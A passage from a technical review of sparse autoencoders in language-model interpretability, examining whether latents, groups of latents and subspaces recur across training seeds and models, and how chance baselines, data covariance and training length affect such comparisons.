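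A further problem is that the theorem can't apply to a circle, the simplest example of a curved concept, in an ordinary SAE. Such an SAE has no negative codes, so two latents can't cover a circle centred on its offset. If they are perpendicular, they reproduce a quarter of the circle exactly and only half of its variance overall. Three latents can cover the circle, but among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which breaks the condition $\mu < 1/3$.

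### Forty-eight known shapes

To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues generated artificial data from 48 manifolds, made up of eight kinds of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments) in six variants each. They placed the manifolds at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, and between 3 and 25 active latents per point, on two million of these points.

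Their score measures capture directly. For each shape, they select the few latents whose decoder directions best explain its contribution to the data, discard all other codes, and compute how much of the contribution's variation the selected latents reproduce. A score near 1 using as many latents as the shape has dimensions would mean that those latents capture the shape.

The score was highest with about four active latents. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes had to share latents, and when more were active, many redundant latents fired at each point and became less specific.

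The shapes occupy 2.6 dimensions on average and each data point contains four of them, so an SAE would need ten or eleven active latents to capture all four completely. With four active latents, it has only one per shape, so the peak at four can't come from capturing most shapes completely. A different measure, based on which latents fire together, showed the clearest groups at about 8 to 16 active latents, which is more consistent with needing ten or eleven.

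The test was also easier than one on a language model would be. Together the 48 shapes occupy about 126 dimensions, so the 128 available are just enough to hold them without overlap. A language model in superposition has to overlap its concepts much more.

### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues trained standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens. They applied the same capture score to the manifolds they had found with their prompts. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents and levelled off only at group sizes well above the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. They conclude that current SAEs are in the diluted regime.

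Because the codes are non-negative, covering every direction in a $k$-dimensional space takes at least $k+1$ latents. This explains only a small part of the excess that Bhalla and colleagues describe, which is often tenfold for diluted manifolds. The published curve averages over manifolds and kinds of SAE, so a few concepts could still have compact groups.

Individual latents responded to limited parts of a manifold. On the circle of days, they were selective for particular days. For the years, most SAEs had latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, as well as latents that carried information about the decade. SAEs trained from two seeds could therefore differ in the kinds of latents they use for the years, as well as in where the boundaries between latents fall. One might combine a decade latent with a digit latent, as in the example of colours and shapes in the previous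 section, while the other uses latents for short runs of years.

If dilution is typical, the groups that should recur across seeds are large, and their latents overlap with each other and with other concepts. Comparing these groups between seeds requires first finding them without knowing the concepts in advance.

### Finding a group from its latents

An earlier method, from Joshua Engels and colleagues, clusters latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, so it needs only the dictionary. That work found that latents for the days of the week and for the months are arranged in circles.

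Bhalla and colleagues argue that decoder similarity isn't a reliable guide to which latents belong together. Latents that capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular, since perpendicular directions span a subspace efficiently. Latents that tile a manifold may also point in quite different directions if they cover distant parts of it. The members of a group do share a pattern in when they fire, so Bhalla and colleagues model that pattern instead.

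They use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It ignores how strongly a latent fires and records only whether it does, with $s_i = 1$ for a latent that is active on a token and $s_i = -1$ for one that isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive latents is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents fire together more often than the rest of the model would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Because all couplings are fitted at once, two latents that are correlated only through a third can have a coupling of zero.

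With only two latents, one can calculate the coupling from four counts:

$$J = \frac14 \ln \frac{n_{\text{both}}\; n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{first only}}\; n_{\text{second only}}}$$

Suppose two latents each fire on 50 out of 1,000 tokens. If they fire together on 40 of them, the coupling is 1.48. If they fire together on only one, fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance, the coupling is −0.24.

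The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a manifold:

| Regime | Size of the group | Latents active at one point | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about the number of dimensions | all of them | mostly positive |
| Shattering | much larger | one or a few | mostly negative |
| Dilution | much larger | several, in overlapping sets | positive and negative |

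Strong couplings of either sign are therefore evidence that latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues take the absolute values of the couplings, apply a standard algorithm for finding communities in a network, and keep a community if its codes have low-dimensional structure.

Mixed signs are weak evidence, because a random collection of unrelated latents could have them too. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround. They recognise that diluted groups don't form clear communities and that latents that serve several concepts blur the signal. The method therefore works least well in the regime where they place current SAEs.

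Mutual exclusion is even harder to detect between rare latents. The unstable latents in GPT-2 fire on 0.18 percent of tokens. Two independent latents that rare would fire together on about three tokens in a million, so distinguishing mutual exclusion from chance takes several million tokens. An SAE with 32,768 latents also has 537 million pairs to test.

### Five measures on nine latents

Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with four simpler measures: decoder cosine, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, the correlation of activation strengths, and pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would by chance. For each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), they used labelled data to pick the three most relevant latents. A good measure should give high similarity within each set of three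 and low similarity between sets.

Ising couplings and conditional firing probability separated the concepts most clearly. Decoder cosine and the correlation of activation strengths both failed. This supports the argument against clustering by direction, but it also shows that some measures based on activations fail.

But the comparison involved only nine latents, with nine pairs within groups and 27 between groups. Bhalla and colleagues chose these latents using the concept labels and judged the measures by how clearly the blocks stood out in a plot. This does not show that a measure can find unknown groups among tens of thousands of latents. The test also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional probability, which is much simpler.

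The whole Ising procedure, applied to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. These examples show that the method can find meaningful groups, but they don't show how many it misses or whether another seed would produce the same ones.

### Matching groups across runs

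Independent component analysis also gives different results from different random starts. The ICASSO procedure checks these results by running the algorithm many times, pooling the estimated components and clustering them by similarity. A component determined by the data should produce a tight cluster with one estimate from each run. An estimate that depends on the random start should end up alone or in a loose cluster.

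One can pool the latents of several SAEs in the same way and count how many clusters contain latents from more than one run. But if a concept needs a group of latents, checking for one estimate per run no longer works, because a good cluster may contain four latents from one run and six from another. The number of clusters then matters a great deal.

Take an invented example with two runs, A and B, that have four latents each. Two latents in each run tile the days of the week:

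- A1 fires from Monday to Thursday, and A2 from Friday to Sunday.
- B1 fires from Wednesday to Saturday, and B2 from Sunday to Tuesday.

Let the similarity of two latents be the number of days on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. A1 and B2 share two out of five days, so their similarity is 0.4, and the same is true of A2 and B1. No pair of day latents has a higher similarity. A3 and B3 both fire on French text and have a similarity of 0.9. A4 fires on legal citations and B4 on fragments of words, and their similarity is 0.02. All remaining similarities are zero.

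Start with eight separate latents and repeatedly merge the two clusters with the highest average similarity:

| Number of clusters | Latest merge | Clusters that contain both runs | Latents in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 7 | A3 with B3 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 8 |
| 6 | A2 with B1 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| 5 | A1 with B2 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 8 |
| 4 | the two clusters of day latents | 2 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
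| 3 | A4 with B4 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |

Four clusters is the sensible choice here. The runs then share a group of latents for days and a latent for French, and each run has one latent of its own. Matching individual latents at a threshold of 0.7 would find only the French pair and leave 75 percent of latents unmatched, while grouping leaves 25 percent unmatched. However, the share of clusters that contain latents from both runs is higher with five clusters, even though the days group is then split in two. It reaches 100 percent with three clusters, but only because A4 and B4 are grouped together despite having almost nothing in common.

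The share of latents in mixed clusters is a better measure here because it stays the same when five clusters become four. But like the share of clusters that are mixed, it reaches 100 percent if merging continues. Even random clusters look shared once they are large enough. Five latents drawn at random from two dictionaries of equal size include latents from both runs about 94 percent of the time.

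A safer procedure would find the groups in each run separately, for example from the couplings between latents, and only then compare them across runs. That way, the groups can't be chosen to match across runs. One would still have to report the result for a range of group sizes.

The closest Bhalla and colleagues come to this is comparing their differently configured SAEs using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one set of weighted points into another with the least total movement. The SAEs agreed only weakly in their decoder directions and slightly better in their activations on random text, but they agreed strongly on inputs from a single manifold. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SAEs preserve the shapes of the manifolds rather than the individual latents.

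This is encouraging for the group view, but good reconstruction already implies part of the result. As they note, an SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their geometry in its codes. Two accurate SAEs would both reflect the circle of days even if neither had an identifiable group of latents for it. Strong agreement on a manifold therefore shows that both codes contain the information, but the SAEs may still organise it in different groups.

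### Concept groups in different models

Other researchers have compared groups of latents chosen by topic, mostly between language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) assigns a latent to a concept group if one of the concept's keywords is among the tokens that activate it most. The paper then pairs each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.

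Since the two models have different coordinate systems, Lan and colleagues compare the decoder directions of the pairs by singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the weighted sums of these dimensions that correlate most strongly across the pairs, and averages the correlations. The score is 1 if some linear map turns one set of directions into the other.

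The table gives the scores for a middle layer of each model, with the average score after randomly shuffling the pairs in brackets.

| Concept group | Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
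| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

All the differences from shuffled pairs are statistically significant except the one for countries in Gemma. The groups also scored higher than random sets of latents of the same size. So related latents have a similar arrangement in different models, at least up to a linear map.

These scores don't measure how much of a group recurs, because Lan and colleagues discard many latents before calculating them. They drop pairs with a low correlation, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs that aren't one-to-one. Across whole dictionaries, 20 to 30 percent of pairs remained for published SAEs and only 2 to 4 percent for most SAEs they trained themselves. A group could lose most of its members and still get a high score if the remaining latents are arranged similarly in both SAEs.

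In an appendix, Lan and colleagues compared whole dictionaries across seeds, but not concept groups. They used two sets of SAEs for Pythia-70M, trained on 100 million tokens with different seeds, which they consider undertrained. SAEs for the same layer had an average SVCCA of 0.376, where an SAE compared with itself scores 1.

The result was very different for two SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on a one-layer model of children's stories. Their SVCCA was 0.73, and removing latents that respond to full stops and padding raised it to 0.94. But the two SAEs' latents already matched individually, with an average cosine of 0.9, so the high score is not evidence of agreement that ordinary matching would have missed. Neither experiment provides a case in which individual latents clearly disagree but their concept groups clearly agree.

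### Sharing partners between models

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) extended the method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in *Semantic Convergence*. They tried one-to-one pairing and many-to-one pairing, in which latents may share a partner. The highest SVCCA between any two layers was 0.73 with one-to-one pairing and 0.69 with many-to-one.

The small drop in SVCCA correlations under many-to-one pairing is not evidence against feature splitting. Many-to-one pairing might be expected to do better if one latent often corresponds to several, but SVCCA isn't suited to showing this. When several latents share a partner, that partner's direction is repeated on one side while the directions on the other side differ, which tends to lower the correlations even if the correspondence is real.

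Son and colleagues also report averages over five "random initializations". These can't be SAE seeds, since the study uses published SAEs throughout.

Both studies also use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which is closer to the idea of a curve with a definite order. RSA correlates the distances between latents in one model with the distances between their partners in the other. Its highest value was only 0.22 for whole layers and about 0.30 for concept groups. So a linear map can align many of the paired latents, but their distances agree much less. If the days formed the same undistorted circle in both models, the distances between their latents should agree as well.

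Son and colleagues then merged concept groups. The combined nature and people group scored 0.63, but the combined countries and people group scored 0.03, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. Son and colleagues suggest that models are unlikely to group countries with people during training. I find this unconvincing, partly because the two results come from different layers. Two groups that each recur should also recur when combined, so the low score may only mean that the country latents matched badly in those layers.

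### Comparing latents by their contexts

Both studies still compare decoder directions once they have paired the latents. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent a latent by the contexts in which it fires instead. They take the tokens that activate it most, weight each by the strength of the activation, and scale the weights to add up to 1. Each token also has a position $z$, given by the model's own activation vector for it. The distance between latents $i$ and $j$ is the lowest cost of moving the weights of one onto the other:

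$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q)$$

where $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from context $p$ to context $q$, and $c$ is the cost of moving one unit of weight between their positions.

The advantage is that two latents can be close without firing on any of the same tokens. Suppose neighbouring days are one unit apart. A latent that fires equally on Monday and Tuesday is then two units from one that fires equally on Wednesday and Thursday, and presumably much further from one that fires on colours. A measure that only counts shared tokens would give zero similarity in both cases. Comparing contexts is therefore a natural way to recognise latents that tile the same manifold.

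Cao and colleagues match latents between layers of one model. They had a language model judge 100 matches for each pair of layers. Between neighbouring layers of GPT-2, it called 68 percent of their matches similar, compared with 66 percent for matching by decoder cosine. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 59 and 20 percent. Part of the advantage over decoder cosine could come from comparing different layers, because their decoder directions don't describe the same activations, a problem that doesn't arise with two seeds at one layer.

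They also tested matching within one layer of Gemma, using latents that respond to sums of two single-digit numbers. One can read the role of these latents from a grid of all 100 sums. Some, for example, fire only if the first number is 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method produced each match preferred the matches based on contexts.

Cao and colleagues used the same distance to reduce circuits of 50 latents to five groups, then checked whether a language model could recognise members of a group from a description of the others. The model succeeded 60 percent of the time in Gemma, against 52 percent when the groups were based on decoder cosine. In GPT-2 both methods scored 69 percent. So grouping by decoder cosine isn't always worse, even though it failed on the nine latents from Llama.

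Cao and colleagues prove that the distance between two latents changes little if each latent's contexts change little, and mention retraining an SAE as one source of such changes. But a new seed may produce latents with quite different contexts, so the proof doesn't imply that seeds agree.

When comparing seeds, it would make more sense to pool the contexts of a whole group before measuring the distance. In the hue example, each latent is 30 degrees away from its nearest counterpart, but both groups of six cover the circle evenly, so the distance between the groups is zero. Group size is still a problem, because two entire dictionaries fire on much the same texts, and their pooled contexts would be almost identical however differently the latents divide them.

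## Does the agreement exceed what chance and the data's shape would produce?

Most measures of agreement give even two sets of random directions a score above zero. This chance baseline rises as the measure gets coarser, because a random direction is unlikely to point the same way as any single latent in another dictionary but almost always lies partly inside a large subspace. SAEs with different seeds also learn from the same activations, which don't fill the space evenly, so two SAEs might share a subspace only because most of the data lie in it.

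### Chance scores for directions, fits and subspaces

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is usually close to zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The highest of $F$ such cosines is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

For 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16, slightly above the 0.14 from a more exact calculation. Both values are far below the 0.7 threshold. Two random dictionaries of this size have 268 million pairs of latents, and the probability that even one pair reaches 0.7 is below one in $10^{100}$. Counts of matched latents therefore need no correction for this kind of chance match.

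Average cosines need more care, especially in few dimensions. In the 8 dimensions of Song and colleagues' toy problem, two random sets of 16 directions average about 0.6 under one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs reached 0.97 against the true directions, far above that level, but the L1 SAEs' final 0.63 is hardly better than chance.

When several latents can combine to rebuild a direction, it is easier to measure the share of the direction's squared length that they reproduce. One partner at the 0.7 cosine similarity threshold reproduces 49 percent. The table shows roughly how much of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions can be reproduced by chance, choosing from 16,384 random latents.

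| What may rebuild the direction | Share of squared length |
|---|---|
| the most similar latent | 2% |
| 2 latents, picked one at a time for the best fit | 4% |
| 8 latents, picked in the same way | 14% |
| a random subspace of 6 dimensions | 0.8% |
| a random subspace of 77 dimensions | 10% |
| a random subspace of 498 dimensions | 65% |
| the whole space | 100% |

The subspace values follow from symmetry. A random direction has the same expected squared length along each of $d$ perpendicular axes, so a subspace of dimension $q$ contains $q/d$ of that squared length on average. The 498 dimensions in the table are the effective rank of the unstable latents in GPT-2. Two unrelated subspaces of that size in a 768-dimensional space have an average overlap of 0.65, so an observed overlap of 0.65 is not evidence of agreement. Principal angles can also suggest agreement where there is none. Two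 498-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 228 dimensions, so at least 228 of their principal angles are zero whatever the SAEs have learned.

One can correct a score $s$ for its chance value $s_0$ by computing

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. An overlap of 0.8 between two 498-dimensional subspaces then becomes 0.43. For two groups of six latents each, the correction would hardly change it. Small groups are therefore a much stricter test of shared structure than the whole set of unstable latents, provided that the researcher doesn't search through many groups for the best match.

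A random cluster of $s$ latents from two equally large dictionaries has about a $1 - 2^{1-s}$ chance of containing latents from both. This chance rises from 50 percent for two latents to 99.8 percent for ten.

### Whether the unstable latents beat random directions

Gerasimov and colleagues don't report a random baseline for their GPT-2 subspaces, but we can calculate one. If each run had about 1,600 unstable latents pointing in random directions, a run's own best subspace with half of the 768 dimensions would capture about 78 percent of their squared length, because it is fitted to chance patterns in that sample. A subspace fitted to another run would capture only 50 percent. In the actual SAEs, the subspace from another run did almost as well as the run's own, so the unstable latents of different runs have something in common.

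The effective rank of the unstable latents also differs from chance. In 768 dimensions, 768 random directions have an effective rank of about 0.80 as a share of the dimensions, and 1,600 have about 0.93. The stable latents, at 0.81, may be spread about as widely as random directions, but the unstable latents, at 0.59 to 0.65, are clearly more concentrated.

These comparisons rule out only the kind of chance in which every direction is equally likely. Latents could instead be random but tend to have four times as much squared length in one half of the dimensions as in the other. With enough latents per run, each run's best 384-dimensional subspace would then closely match the favoured half and contain about 80 percent of the other run's squared length. This would happen even if the two dictionaries shared only that tendency, which could come from the activations.

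### Studies that compare scores with random dictionaries

Two projects presented at ICML in 2026 measured agreement between seeds relative to a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* computes a separate baseline from random dictionaries for each measure it uses. It also treats the comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Five runs give ten pairs, and each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run affects four scores. The ten scores therefore carry less information than ten independent scores would.

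In the settings with little computing power and a fixed store of activations, reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5 percent of the random baseline. Longer training raised the similarity. The study also measures whether latents agree in their activations, the inputs on which they fire and their causal effects. Agreement in activations and function lagged behind agreement in direction. The study includes further tests on streamed activations and on synthetic data with known directions.

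ICML also lists the same abstract, word for word, under the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*. The two entries almost certainly describe one study, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The second project, Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives the chance value of the mean best cosine from the distribution of the largest cosines between random directions. The predictions were within 0.03 percent of simulated baselines in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, when agreement between seeds was still close to chance. TopK SAEs then kept converging for more than 1,000 epochs and ended with a mean best cosine of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance value. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai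 and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in SAEs trained on different amounts of data. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of its latents had a strict match in the 500-million-token SAE.

Multiples of chance can mislead when models have different numbers of dimensions. Liu's SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance in Pythia-410M, compared with 2.44 for the arithmetic model, even though their mean best cosine must have been lower. The arithmetic model has only 128 dimensions and a chance value of about 0.30, so its score could not exceed 3.3 times chance. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, and with at most about ten thousand latents the chance value is around 0.1, so the mean best cosine must be somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

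Beating a random dictionary also doesn't guarantee that the shared directions are meaningful. When Liu reset latents that had stopped firing, the mean best cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the score of SAEs trained without resets. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure rather than to anything the SAEs had learned. A common way to reset latents is to point them at badly reconstructed inputs, and two runs on the same data may well pick similar inputs. Whatever caused the jump here, comparing the SAEs with random directions can't reveal it.

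### Rotating a dictionary

In real dictionaries, some latents crowd together and others are isolated, unlike random directions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested whether this crowding could produce matches by itself in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves all the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair reached a cosine of 0.7 after the rotation. The dictionaries were for Pythia-70M and had 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions, for which the formula above gives a best cosine of about 0.19 if the directions are evenly spread.

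They also found that latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Crowding alone separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.816, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When they instead labelled latents by their similarity to the rotated dictionary, the AUROC was 0.501. So crowded latents don't recur merely because a dense region offers more possible partners.

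Lim and colleagues consider another explanation for the matches, based on the shared-subspace view. If every run fills the same region with latents, a latent in a crowded area might have a match above 0.7 that happens to lie nearby but represents something else. To check this, they correlated the latents' activations. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so matched latents seem to be true counterparts. This is good evidence about the latents that recur individually, but little evidence about whether the unmatched latents share a subspace.

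A random rotation does not control for the shape of the data. It preserves the angles between a dictionary's vectors but turns them away from the directions in which the activations vary most. If two dictionaries agree because both follow those directions, the rotation destroys that agreement, and the original score will look meaningful by comparison.

Lim and colleagues cite an earlier case in which baselines mattered, a 2026 study by Gröger, Wen and Brbić of whether neural networks converge towards the same representation of the world. Calibrating the measures removed most of the apparent convergence in global similarity, but agreement about which data points are close neighbours persisted.

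### How uneven the activations are

Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component alone accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in middle-layer activations across the ten language models they studied. In GPT-2 the share is 97 percent. Sometimes this concentration comes from a single position in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token reduces the share from 97 to 3 percent, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7 percent.

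Nearly all the variance in Qwen's activations lies along the first principal component, so any measure that weights directions by variance will mostly reflect that component. The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but leave 33 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Two SAEs could therefore agree on nearly all the variance while having little in common outside that component.

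The overlap that Gerasimov and colleagues measured is less vulnerable to this, because all decoder directions have the same length and count equally, and because so few latents are tiles. When Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component from the training data, the share of matched latents was still between 44 and 68 percent, so a single dominant direction doesn't explain most of the agreement between individual latents either.

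The remaining variance is probably still uneven. Training minimises squared error, so a latent that points along a high-variance direction usually reduces the loss more than one that points along a low-variance direction. An SAE with 16,384 latents can therefore distribute them according to the variance in much the same way in every run, even if the exact directions within each region are accidental. Its subspaces would then recur for a reason unrelated to features.

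### Controls for the shape of the data

Three comparisons would help to separate this explanation from the claim that unstable latents occupy a region of their own. Each replaces the other run's unstable subspace with another of the same dimension:

- **Other latents from the same run.** If the subspace of the other run's stable latents holds just as much of the unstable latents' squared length, then the unstable latents don't have a region of their own. A fair version would use stable latents that fire equally rarely, since unstable latents fire less than half as often on average.
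- **Principal components of the activations.** If the leading components do as well as the other run's latents, the SAE adds nothing to what the covariance of the activations already reveals. The covariance records how much the activations vary along each direction and how the dimensions vary together.
- **Shuffled labels.** One can label random latents in each run as "unstable", keeping the number the same, and repeat the comparison. If their subspaces transfer between runs equally well, then the transfer is a property of the whole dictionary.

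Gerasimov and colleagues report none of these controls for real models. They compare stable latents only with stable latents from another run, and unstable latents only with unstable ones. Since the subspaces of both classes transfer well, those of randomly chosen latents might too. The paper compares its results with random subspaces only for synthetic data, where the researchers built the shared plane themselves.

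The best evidence against the objection is a classifier that recognises unstable latents from their decoder directions and works almost as well on another run. Both classes of latents come from SAEs trained on the same activations, so a general tendency to follow the variance can't by itself distinguish them. With shuffled labels, the classifier would have nothing to learn, and its F1 score should fall from around 0.7 to about 0.2 or less.

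The covariance could still explain why the two classes point in different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues themselves suggest that unstable latents may lie in directions to which the reconstruction loss gives little weight. They tested a loss that gives more weight to errors in directions with little variance:

$$r^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r$$

Here $r$ is the reconstruction error, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary squared error, and raising $\alpha$ towards 1 gives more weight to low-variance directions. This loss reduced the number of unstable latents but made explained variance much worse. The result fits their suggestion but doesn't show where the unstable latents are.

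If they do lie mainly in the low-variance directions, both the transferable classifier and the recurring subspace follow from the covariance, which is the same for every seed. The comparison with principal components should therefore include the low-variance components as well as the leading ones. If the region contains spelling information, as the automatically written explanations suggest, its recurrence would be evidence about the model. Both could be true, because a model could store spelling information in low-variance directions.

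### SAEs trained on a random transformer

Gerasimov and colleagues ran one strong control on individual latents. They repeated the SAE training on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. This network has learned nothing about language, although its activations still depend on the text. A large share of latents was stable across a wide range of cosine thresholds for the trained GPT-2, but most were unstable for the random one.

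So training SAEs on transformer activations does not automatically make individual latents recur. Lim and colleagues worry that latents in their experiment may have been easier to match because every run saw the data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a shared order. But if a shared order were enough to produce stable latents, the SAEs for the random model in the control should also have had many of them.

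The automatic explanations of latents were a much worse test, because SAEs trained on the random GPT-2 could still get high scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) had already found similar scores for trained and random models. This happens because even a random network gives different words different activations, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe.

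The control doesn't settle the question for subspaces, because Gerasimov and colleagues don't report subspace overlap or effective rank for the random GPT-2. Its activations are probably uneven too, so SAEs trained on them might share subspaces even though their latents rarely match. That would seriously weaken the view that recurring subspaces reflect learned structure. Even if subspaces recurred only in the trained model, that wouldn't fully confirm the view. Training also changes the covariance of the model's activations, which could produce the shared subspaces.

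### Keeping the covariance and removing the rest

A better control would keep the covariance of the trained model's activations and remove all other structure. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied this control to two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the layer's activations, then matched latents from ordinary SAEs to latents from these surrogate SAEs.

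Li counted a matched pair of latents as passing if removing one changed the model's output in nearly the same way as removing the other. Between ordinary SAEs with different seeds, 12 to 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. Between ordinary and surrogate SAEs, only one of 5,120 pairs passed. No pair passed when Li matched latents to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random during training, or when Li shuffled the matches between ordinary SAEs.

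So for individual latents in these models, covariance is not enough to produce counterparts with the same effect. The surrogates also show how much structure the covariance misses. At layer 11 of DINOv2, SAEs with 3,072 latents had an average of 76 active on real activations and 376 on Gaussian data. Even with more active latents, the surrogate SAEs left 7.4 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 4.5 percent for the SAEs on real activations.

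The result may not extend to subspaces, because surrogate data has the same high-variance and low-variance directions as the real data. Two SAEs trained on surrogate data could share subspaces along these directions without having a single latent in common. The decisive test for GPT-2 would compare the subspaces of unstable latents in ordinary SAEs with equally large subspaces in SAEs trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance as GPT-2's activations. Nobody seems to have run this test yet.

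## Would better training remove the disagreement?

Two runs may disagree because neither SAE is well trained. If longer training or a better method makes individual latents recur across seeds, the mismatches came from flaws in the SAEs, and little is left for subspaces or groups to explain. If some latents still don't recur, the case for these coarser units is stronger but not proved, because each run may have stopped in a different local minimum, and more training often won't get it out.

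### Agreement improves long after reconstruction

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when training is finished. In Liu's SAEs for arithmetic modulo 113, agreement between seeds was still rising after 1,000 epochs, long after reconstruction had levelled off. A thousand epochs is less training than it sounds, because there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to combine. If each pair gives one activation vector, 1,000 epochs come to about 13 million vectors, far fewer than most SAEs for language models see.

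Liu also trained SAEs on Pythia-410M with widths from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations. Stability appeared to depend on whether this ratio passed a threshold, but the threshold disappeared with enough training, and stability at every width ended at a similar multiple of chance. So the lower agreement that Paulo and Belrose found in wider SAEs could be partly because wide SAEs need longer to train, although their runs already used 8 billion tokens.

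Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million, holding the number of optimisation steps fixed. The share of latents with a strict match rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million. These figures don't measure how well two 500-million-token SAEs would match each other, so 29 percent could be close to the maximum or far below it.

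Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grow without limit, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training approaches the lowest possible loss, and that all SAEs with that loss have the same directions up to order. But the second assumption is what is in dispute, and if several different dictionaries reach the lowest loss, the theorem is no reason to expect more data to make SAEs from different seeds agree.

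Longer training can greatly increase agreement between seeds. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on Pythia-70M and compared three seeds at several stages. Excluding latents that recurred in only one of the other two seeds, the share that recurred in both rose from 15 percent after 50 million tokens to 76 percent after 1 billion. Someone who compared the seeds only at 50 million tokens would have concluded that few latents are reproducible.

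### What longer training leaves behind

Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens from GPT-2. The share of unstable latents, which reappear in at most 5 percent of the other runs, fell at first, then levelled off near 8 percent. They report both 8.0 and 9.8 percent for 1 billion tokens, so the last tenfold increase in training removed few or no unstable latents. About 1,300 of the 16,384 latents in each dictionary were still unstable at the end.

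The share of stable latents kept rising over the same range, though more and more slowly. Since the unstable share had stopped falling, the new stable latents must have come mainly from the intermediate group, which reappears in only some runs. Intermediate latents account for most of the failures to find a partner, so longer training reduces the larger part of the disagreement. It leaves the disagreement due to unstable latents, which the shared-subspace view depends on.

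Some SAEs hardly become more stable with more training. When Lim and colleagues used 256 active latents instead of 64, only 3.4 percent of latents were stable after 1 billion tokens, and the share stayed close to zero throughout training. Dead latents explain only part of this, since only about 16 percent of the latents that fired were stable.

The spark condition suggests a reason, because it can't hold when the number of active latents exceeds half the number of dimensions. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so the condition can hold for at most 256 active latents. At that point sparsity does little to single out one dictionary, and more training can't add a constraint that is missing from the design. The GPT-2 SAEs are far from this limit, with 64 active latents in 768 dimensions, so something else must explain their remaining 8 percent.

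### Constraining the weights

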